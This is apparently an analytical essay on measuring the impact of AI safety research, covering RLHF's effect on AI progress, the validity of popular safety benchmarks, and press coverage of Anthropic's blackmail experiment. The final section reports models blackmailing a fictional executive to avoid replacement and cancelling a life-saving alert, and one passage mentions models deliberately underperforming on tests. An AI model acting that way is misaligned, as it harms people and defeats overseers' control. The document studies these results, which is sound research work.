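Christiano defended RLHF research in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that researchers can make a reasonable case for how a method will eventually fail, but they learn more by building and studying it. Before RLHF worked, he said, few people outside the safety community were interested in hearing that it would fail on some speculative problem, and much safety research addressed problems that RLHF would solve anyway. More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge and are trained on the judge's verdicts, much as RLHF trains a model on human comparisons.

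He also thought that the harm was small. In his view, RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at that point because supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, works nearly as well, and as the method became more valuable, it also became more certain that someone else would develop it. In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own contribution, and the effect of the method after companies adopted it could be much larger.

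Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this to RLHF, the only substantial difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano objected that if GPT-3, the leadership of Google and the invention of better model designs each received credit on that scale, the effects would add up to far more than the investment they were meant to explain. Explaining his reasoning, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 to $500 billion, that about half of this could vary with circumstances, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50 to $125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount.

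With investment defined so broadly, Christiano was probably willing to accept the figure, which came to 2% to 5% of the total. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, roughly five times as much, because he expected the new money to aim at that goal more directly than most AI spending and saw some chance that the race would matter a great deal. Neither had data for converting dollars into weeks, and both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was one ingredient.

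### What would have happened without it

Estimating RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's effect requires knowing how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without it. Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences between the two. A commenter who had run small conversation tests on text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better. OpenAI said that its models might also differ in their training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

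The earlier model had also learned from human ratings, so the two models differ in how they used human feedback. Comparing them doesn't show how a chatbot trained without any would have behaved. If nobody had developed reward models for language, companies could still have collected ratings and trained on the best answers, a simpler method that achieves some of the same improvement.

Another piece of evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile to users in February 2023. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next-best technique produced something no company could sell, and Ngo also relies on the case. But the case rests on Branwen's guess, and Sydney had other problems. One commenter pointed out that it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's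 LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. This suggests Microsoft trained it badly. Sydney also read web pages, where some users planted text to provoke it.

Still, the case shows why average quality may be the wrong comparison. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers, and two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in how often they threaten a customer. If RLHF's main advantage was in preventing rare but embarrassing answers, Christiano could be right that the differences were modest and Habryka could be right that the commercial effect was large.

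Ngo makes a bolder claim about the technical gain. He quotes OpenAI's statement that people preferred the small InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger, and adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had already had supervised training. If so, the result would directly contradict Christiano's view that supervised learning does nearly as well. But this appears to be a misreading, because the InstructGPT paper's abstract compares the small model with plain GPT-3. The factor of 100 would then reflect the full training method, including supervised training on human-written answers, so it doesn't show how much the reward model added. Ngo also accepts, after an objection from the researcher Beth Barnes, that the small model may have learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it, which could make the factor much smaller.

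Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether and when others would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Christiano answered that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought that Schulman, who also cared about safety, might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that the method removed a commercial bottleneck.

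Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4, if not before. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so by his account not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed that discovery only briefly. However, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, so the short gap between the releases is little evidence of what would have happened without RLHF.

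### Capabilities work under the name of alignment

Ngo extends Habryka's point from one company to three. Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, later said that he had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy, but that a real chatbot needed it. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that Anthropic was building the assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

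This matters for the claim that someone else would have done the work. When people at each company make that claim, and the someone else is a former colleague at another company who says the same, each person can be right that their own effect was small even though the group's effect was large. A funder asking about one paper and a historian asking about the whole line of research may therefore reach very different answers from the same citations. Ngo's history leaves open how long people outside this circle would have taken. A product that reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months gave every rival a reason to copy it, but that reason was harder to see before the product existed.

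Christiano also defended RLHF by appealing to an overhang, meaning progress that people could make quickly because the ingredients already exist. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly. Ngo replied that safety researchers have used this reasoning to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other constraint would slow things down later. If they speed up every input, no constraint is left. A commenter defended Christiano's argument, saying that the pace of progress matters most once systems are nearly dangerous. If those systems arrive earlier, less computing power is available to drive the last steps, so people have more time when it is most useful. Another commenter doubted that it had worked out this way, since AI now seems likely to speed up its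 own development during a boom in hardware spending. This dispute is unresolved, so it remains unclear whether ChatGPT's earlier arrival did any harm.

Ngo says he cannot reliably judge whether faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He accuses people of choosing prestigious, well-paid work and then finding safety reasons for it, and argues that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have written much the same RLHF papers. If he is right, the label "safety research" is poor evidence of a paper's effect. But work done for bad reasons can still have good results, so the researchers' motives are not enough to show whether RLHF lowered AI risk.

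### Safety methods that companies want

Sam Marks, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave the opposing case in a reply to Ngo's essay. He says many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help companies sell AI. A capability side effect therefore doesn't prove that the research failed. Marks adds that things could be worse, since today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out something like their reasoning in words that people can monitor. However, he credits this mostly to the choice to build AI from language models, so his examples support the broader research programme more than RLHF itself.

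A safety method is more likely to be used if it also makes the product sell better. A method that makes a model safer but less useful needs either a company willing to lose money or a regulator able to force its use. RLHF needed neither. It clearly completed the first three of the four steps from a paper to lower risk: people noticed it, used it, and changed how models behave. Many safety papers never get past the first step. On this view, a side effect on capabilities is part of getting a safety method adopted, and a community that refused to accept it would produce mainly papers that other safety researchers read.

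RLHF's commercial appeal also reduces the credit it deserves, because companies have their own reasons to fix faults that customers can see. A commenter on the essay argues that safety researchers gain little by solving such problems early, since companies would have dealt with them anyway, and that they would have done better to work on less visible problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve. Christiano's answer to a similar objection in 2023 was that most of science consists of making things happen sooner. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well. If RLHF arrived a year early, research on its failures and the commercial race both started a year early, and it would be inconsistent to credit RLHF with the first while dismissing the second as inevitable.

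RLHF may also cause harm unrelated to speed. It trains a model to avoid outputs that look bad to people, but some bad outputs look fine. Critics worry that RLHF hides the symptoms of deeper faults and reassures the people who should be looking for them. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that a model trained with it gives them more realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers.

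### One count with two possible signs

Suppose that RLHF averted 300 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe) by making models better behaved and easier to study, and that each week by which it brought powerful AI forward cost 50, because people had less time to prepare. Both numbers are invented. The weeks come from the ranges that Christiano and Habryka gave for ChatGPT, and for simplicity the calculation charges all of them to RLHF:

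2 weeks: 300 − 2 × 50 = +200 microdooms averted

12 weeks: 300 − 12 × 50 = −300 microdooms averted

The papers have the same number of citations in both lines. The result changes sign at six weeks, which is between the two men's ranges. If the overhang argument is right, each week of earlier start does less than 50 in harm, or even helps, and the second line could turn positive. If companies would soon have fixed the same faults without RLHF, the 300 should be smaller and the first line could turn negative.

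Wider use would not show whether the net effect is positive or negative either. If twice as many developers had adopted the method, doubling both the benefit and the number of weeks, the two results would be +400 and −600. A higher citation count might then correctly indicate a larger effect, but a funder would still not know whether to want more papers like it.

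## Safety benchmarks: whether the popular ones are the good ones

Citations of the RLHF papers mix people who used the method with people who only mentioned it. Safety benchmarks should be an easier case, because researchers who cite a benchmark have often run it, so the citation is better evidence of use than most. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can compare AI models on the same items. A safety benchmark tests a property that people want for safety, such as refusing to help with a crime or treating people alike whatever their race.

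Popularity also matters more for benchmarks, because other people use the popular ones to measure their own progress. Someone who invents a defence shows that it works by raising a well-known score. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), major AI companies often publish such scores when they release a model and present them as signs of progress on safety. If a popular benchmark measures the wrong thing, many people will improve the wrong thing and believe they have reduced a risk.

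### Thirty-one benchmarks and their code

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that correlate with a benchmark's popularity. They collected 31 benchmark papers from the two years after ChatGPT's release, covering three problems of language models: hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads). They used 382 other papers on the same problems as controls.

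Two doctoral researchers then tried to run the code, working separately, with a limit of four hours per repository. The team kept the better of the two results. Code ran without changes for 39% of the benchmarks, or 12 of 31. But the 31 include four papers with no public repository and three that had published data or other material without code. Of the 24 with code to run, half ran as published, nine ran after repairs and three did not run at all. (Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of repositories need modification, but that figure counts the seven papers without code.)

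Most of the failures came from mismatched versions of software libraries or from file paths that exist only on the author's computer. Getting an example to run took about two hours on average. Repairs can also affect results. When an update to OpenAI's software library broke some of the benchmarks, the two testers fixed the same failures in different ways, so the scores that two papers report on the same benchmark may come from different code.

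As their main measure of popularity, Chu and colleagues used citations per day since release, without self-citations, which is a finer version of age-adjusted citations. They compared it with other quantities by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The citation rate had a correlation of 0.71 with the highest h-index among a paper's authors. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

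Benchmarks whose code ran also had a higher citation rate than those without accessible code (p = 0.004), and so did the subset whose code ran unmodified (p = 0.005). Benchmarks whose code needed repairs showed no significant difference. The comparison group was only about seven papers that had published no code, so the result doesn't show that researchers avoid broken benchmarks. Only three repositories failed to run, too few to test that properly.

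Chu and colleagues also scored the code with two programs that inspect it without running it, and recorded how actively its authors maintained it. None of these eight measures had a significant correlation with citations or stars. But with 27 repositories and a correction for eight tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant, so they could have missed a moderate one.

The correlation between a benchmark's citation rate and the rate at which its repository gained GitHub stars was 0.47, so each measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. Which benchmarks are popular therefore depends partly on whether popularity is measured by citations or stars. The benchmarks had significantly more stars than the control papers, but not significantly more citations.

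The figure of 0.71 is hard to interpret. A famous name may attract citations that then attract more, or prominent researchers may build better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations because they had no measure of a benchmark's scientific quality. The h-index is calculated from citations, so the figure partly reflects that much-cited authors get cited. The paper's regression might have helped, but it fits eight predictors to 31 papers, and the team advises against relying on it.

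They also surveyed 42 researchers in the field. Of these, 36 said they expect a benchmark's code to run after some debugging. Twenty said better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference. Four mentioned that a blog post from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can make a benchmark visible, an effect the study didn't measure.

The study uses a small sample from three topics and reports correlations, not causes. It uses citations as a proxy for adoption because nobody keeps a record of which benchmarks people run. Popularity may even do some harm. Only 6% of the benchmarks included guidance on responsible use in their repositories, and one widely cited repository held 940 successful harmful answers in plain text with no warning. The most important limit is that good code doesn't make a benchmark valid, since even flawless code can produce a meaningless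 score if the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

### One capability score behind many safety scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests one way a safety benchmark can lack validity. If the benchmark's items are hard to understand, a larger model will do better on them simply because it is more capable, and its developer can then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

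To detect it, they first needed one number for how capable a model is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. Principal component analysis then found the weights w for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1:

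capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The team then ran the models on each safety benchmark, reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capability score. The correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged about 0.68, so a safety benchmark near that level is about as close to capability as capability benchmarks are to one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

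| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Which answers people prefer | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA 0.78, QuALITY 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
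| Social bias | Discrim-Eval 0.33, CrowS-Pairs 0.29, BBQ (ambiguous questions) −0.37 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI −0.46 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The negative figures mean that stronger models did worse. This is almost inevitable for WMDP, because it tests dangerous knowledge and stronger models know more. The figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

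Results on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depend heavily on the scoring rule. A common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Lower scores are better. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model that is always certain and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score, 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

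Ren and colleagues also thought that popularity makes the problem worse. A benchmark's creators can explain how to use it properly, but users ignore them. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, whose text doesn't contain the answer, and others whose text does. On the ambiguous questions, a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. The other questions serve as a comparison and mostly test reading, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure. Once such a score is popular, developers are under pressure to raise it by any means, which is an example of the Goodhart effect. The easiest way is to build a more capable model, and they are already doing that.

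A safety benchmark can be good even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because stronger models do make fewer careless mistakes, and some of those mistakes are dangerous. But if scaling up models would have raised the score anyway, researchers who raise it a little earlier deserve less credit, since their counterfactual effect is small. The correlations also come from models of very different sizes, and almost any test that requires understanding language will separate a tiny model from a huge one. A company choosing between two equally capable models could still learn something from TruthfulQA.

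A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Later tests of the same question

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as bias or refusal. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark do.

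Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Weak agreement may mean either that one of the benchmarks is invalid or that a word like "bias" covers several separate things that each need a test. Either way, a developer who reports one score has not covered the concept.

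Their clearest case is again BBQ, whose accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report in recent commercial model releases. This is the best evidence so far that a popular safety benchmark can be a poor one. Ren and colleagues had warned about part of BBQ two years earlier, apparently with little effect on what companies publish.

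Scores can fail in simpler ways too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

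F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. This known weakness of F1 can be found with simple arithmetic.

Three of the four benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, getting only 4% right. A low harm score on AgentHarm may partly reflect weakness, since a model that can't do the task also looks safe. Wang and colleagues object to using one benchmark as a stand-in for the others. They don't conclude that any of them is invalid,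 because they measure different behaviours.

They also found that correlations across a few models are unreliable. With seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure of harmless records was −0.64. With 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren's 26 models and Chu's 31 benchmarks are larger samples, but still too small for their moderate figures to deserve much trust.

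The scoring rule also affected how closely R-Judge results tracked scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the same records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless. A benchmark can therefore look like a capability test or a separate safety test, depending on which score its users report.

One advantage of popular benchmarks is that people are more likely to check them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that several of the most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits, and treats this as a sign that the field is maturing. Obscure benchmarks may have just as many faults that nobody has looked for, so the evidence does not show that popular benchmarks are worse than the rest. Nobody appears to have measured both popularity and validity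 for the same set of benchmarks, which is what it would take to find out. Chu and colleagues measured popularity but not validity, and Desai and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks without citation counts.

### How to build a better one

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks against the practice of safety engineering, in which risk depends on how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences are. The review found that 81% of the benchmarks test only well-known risks, with items fixed in advance. It also found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. Just 38% base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

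Their ten recommendations follow from these gaps. They want benchmark builders to state what a test leaves out and to look for failures nobody has listed yet. Scores should reflect how often a failure would happen in real use and how serious it would be, and builders should state the uncertainty. Builders should also define the property they are testing, record exact model versions and settings, draw items from real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns.

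One recommendation comes with a formula:

estimated frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But in a large collection of real conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05% and requests for sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying these gives about 1 self-harm failure in every 90,000 requests of all kinds and 1 sexual-content failure in every 110, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints a failure frequency of 0.0012 for sexual content, but its own inputs give 0.0090.) The formula would still mislead anyone who used it without a measure of severity, the other half of the engineers' definition, because a single bad answer to a suicidal person may matter more than many explicit stories.

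We don't yet know whether benchmarks built this way would predict harm better. Yu and colleagues built a demonstration that tests how chatbots answer teenagers with mental-health problems, and used a language model to grade the answers. The model's grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 answers. Following the recommendations would also take a lot of work, and benchmark builders may get little credit for it if citations mostly go to prominent authors and code that runs.

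The ten recommendations cover risks from what a model says or does when someone tests it, but catastrophes may depend on behaviour that appears only outside the test. For example, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out that a model could deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A benchmark could therefore follow all ten recommendations and still be weak evidence about how a model behaves outside the test.

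### Who checks the claims

Independent checks might establish that a safety result is sound, even if counts can't. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for evidence of such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), two on interpretability and one on robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

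The 95% confidence interval for zero out of ten runs from 0 to 27.8%, assuming a random sample. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, so nobody has checked his judgement, and he calls the figures indicative. He argues that the upper limit is still low enough to show that independent verification isn't common. However, his measure covers only what a paper itself cites, so it would miss later checks by other teams. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

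The pilot also found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously. The four that reported worst-case or adversarial results were the three on safety evaluation and the one on robustness, where such testing is the subject. In a separate audit, Navaie's team scored eight influential papers, including OpenAI's two much-cited RLHF papers, against a list of good practices. The papers scored near zero on structured accounts of uncertainty in every research area the audit covered. The team didn't choose the eight at random, but the result suggests that heavy citation doesn't ensure this kind of rigour.

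Everyone who runs a benchmark repeats part of the original work, but this does little to show that the benchmark is valid. A user who repairs the code, gets a score and moves on has tested whether the program runs, not whether the score measures what the benchmark's name suggests. Hundreds of teams could run BBQ and get consistent numbers without noticing that it ranks models by reasoning ability. Finding that out took a comparison with other benchmarks, which few users have a reason to make.

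### What a much-cited benchmark shows

A high citation count is fair evidence that people noticed a benchmark, and better evidence that they used it than the same count would be for a theoretical paper. A highly cited benchmark is also likely to have a prominent author and somewhat likely to have code that runs. Its use may also lead to changes in models, because developers work to raise the scores they publish, but we can't tell from the citation count whether those changes make models safer.

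If companies keep reporting a bias score that mostly measures reasoning, each stronger generation of models will seem less biased even if its bias hasn't changed. So when a safety benchmark becomes popular, funders should pay someone outside the original team to check what it measures before deciding whether to fund more like it.

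## The blackmail experiment: which safety results reach the news

Journalists decide which safety results most people outside research hear about. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive, and both the business press and local television reported it. Such coverage would raise an attention score by the same amount whether it warned people of a real danger or misled them about a contrived one.

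### Sixteen models and an affair

Nolan (2025) described the experiment for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4, its flagship model at the time, in a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The model learned from them that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its responses, and they designed the situation to leave it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair.

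Anthropic had already published that result in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests. *Agentic Misalignment* extended the work to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79% of the time. In a more extreme scenario, when models faced replacement and their goal conflicted with the executive's plans, most cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

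These rates apply only to models already in the scenario. The chance that a deployed AI agent blackmails someone is the chance that it meets such a situation, multiplied by the chance that it then chooses blackmail. Suppose, hypothetically, that one deployment in 100,000 meets the situation. A model with a 96% rate would attempt blackmail in about 9.6 of every million deployments, and one with a 79% rate in 7.9. If one deployment in 100 met it, the figures would be 9,600 and 7,900. How often agents meet such situations matters far more than the differences between models, and the experiment did not measure it.

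Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the blackmail one. However, they also wrote that the models had not misbehaved by accident but had "calculated it as the optimal path", and that the consistency across models from different developers pointed to a more fundamental risk.

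A contrived test can still be useful. In this one, models that normally refuse harmful requests resorted to blackmail, though nobody had asked them to do anything harmful. Companies planning to give agents access to email and files have reason to learn about this behavior before it occurs in real use.

### Which caveats survived

Nolan quoted at length the caveat about forced choices, along with the remark that the fatal scenario was contrived. But the headline used the top of the range, and the article gave rates for only five of the 16 models. The local television station Fox 29 ran *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, which noted near the end that the scenarios were fictional and added that Anthropic was releasing its methods so that others could test the findings. The trade site PYMNTS included the main caveat in its headline, *Agentic AI Systems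 Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*.

All three stories mentioned the artificial setting, though someone who read only the Fox headline would have missed it. No headline conveyed how unlikely the situations were.

Measuring how much the drama contributed to the coverage would require comparing the study with an equally sound safety result from the same weeks that journalists ignored, and nobody appears to keep a list of such results. A less dramatic finding from the same study is a partial substitute, since the company, date and quality of evidence are the same. The researchers found that instructing models not to behave harmfully was not enough to stop them. This may be the most useful result for a company about to deploy an agent, because an instruction is the first safeguard that most would try. PYMNTS reported it, under the subheading "Murder in the Server Room", but Nolan left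 it out. One omission is weak evidence, but the finding has no villain or victim, which makes it harder to turn into a story.

### Where exaggeration starts

The dramatic material in these reports came from Anthropic, and other fields show a similar pattern. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Coders checked whether each release and story gave readers more direct advice than the original paper, made stronger causal claims from a correlation, or drew conclusions about people from work on animals, cells or simulations.

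| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after a sober release | Exaggerated releases with coverage | Sober releases with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

About six in seven news stories overstated what an animal study meant for people when the press release did, compared with about one in ten when it didn't. Journalists therefore added some exaggeration of their own, but much less than they passed on from press releases.

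Exaggeration did not clearly lead to more coverage. None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant, and Sumner and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of an effect, which may be slightly too strong. The gap favours exaggeration by about seven points in all three rows, and the confidence intervals extend to more than 20 points. The study was also observational, so press officers may have exaggerated most when a finding was dull, which would hide a benefit.

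Caveats did not seem to put journalists off either. Among releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, though few releases had one. The share of releases that reached the news ranged from 8% to 87% across universities and had almost no correlation with how much each university exaggerated. Something else, perhaps the subject or the university's name, must explain most of that range.

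*Agentic Misalignment* fits this pattern, since it made the news despite its prominent caveats. But researchers can also gain attention by building drama into the experiment, which Sumner's method would miss. Researchers who choose an extramarital affair as the model's leverage can describe their scenario accurately and still have a better headline than researchers who choose an accounting error.

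### Interesting and less reliable

Interesting results may also be less reliable on average. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of papers from three projects that had repeated published experiments. According to *Pandora's Box*, the results held up for 39% of the psychology studies, 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had 16 more citations a year, based on 80 replications, according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate 'get more citations'*. In *Nature* and *Science*, the eight failures had 38 to 44 more a year than the 13 successes. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

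Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. A simple example shows how this could make interest and soundness negatively related in print. Suppose that half of all submitted papers are interesting, half are sound, and the two properties are unrelated. If a journal accepts every paper with at least one of these properties, all its dull papers are sound but only half of its interesting ones are. News editors who pick the most interesting published papers would then draw from the less reliable group. Gneezy said in the Times of San Diego that media and Twitter attention to appealing findings "does not make them true".

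Other researchers have disputed the link. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict whether a psychology result replicates. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) notes that two earlier analyses of the psychology project found slightly more citations for successful replications, though neither result was significant. Clark and colleagues also compared each of 228 papers' citations before and after its results failed to replicate, and estimated that citations fell 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year. This contradicts the claim that a failed replication makes no difference to citations. It does not contradict the claim that unreliable papers are cited more to begin with, since a paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have far more than others. The samples behind that second claim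 are small, especially the 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*.

Some coverage of this research was inaccurate. The difference of 16 citations a year added up to 153 over the period studied, as Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* correctly reported. But UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, stated that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less", and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* reported that non-replicable papers were cited over 150 times more often. Both presented the difference as a ratio. As in Sumner's data, the error was in the press release before it reached the magazine.

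A result's fame is therefore no reason to trust it more, though none of this shows that the blackmail result is wrong. The same comparison is not yet possible for AI safety, where Navaie's pilot study suggested that independent replications are rare.

### Does a post bring citations?

Attention on social media could also raise a paper's citations, in which case the citation count would partly measure publicity. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied the X accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, which post new AI papers to large audiences. They matched each posted paper to one on a similar topic from the same year and the same conference or journal, with authors similar in number and standing. Papers that AK posted had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For papers that Komatsuzaki posted,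 the medians were 31 and 12.

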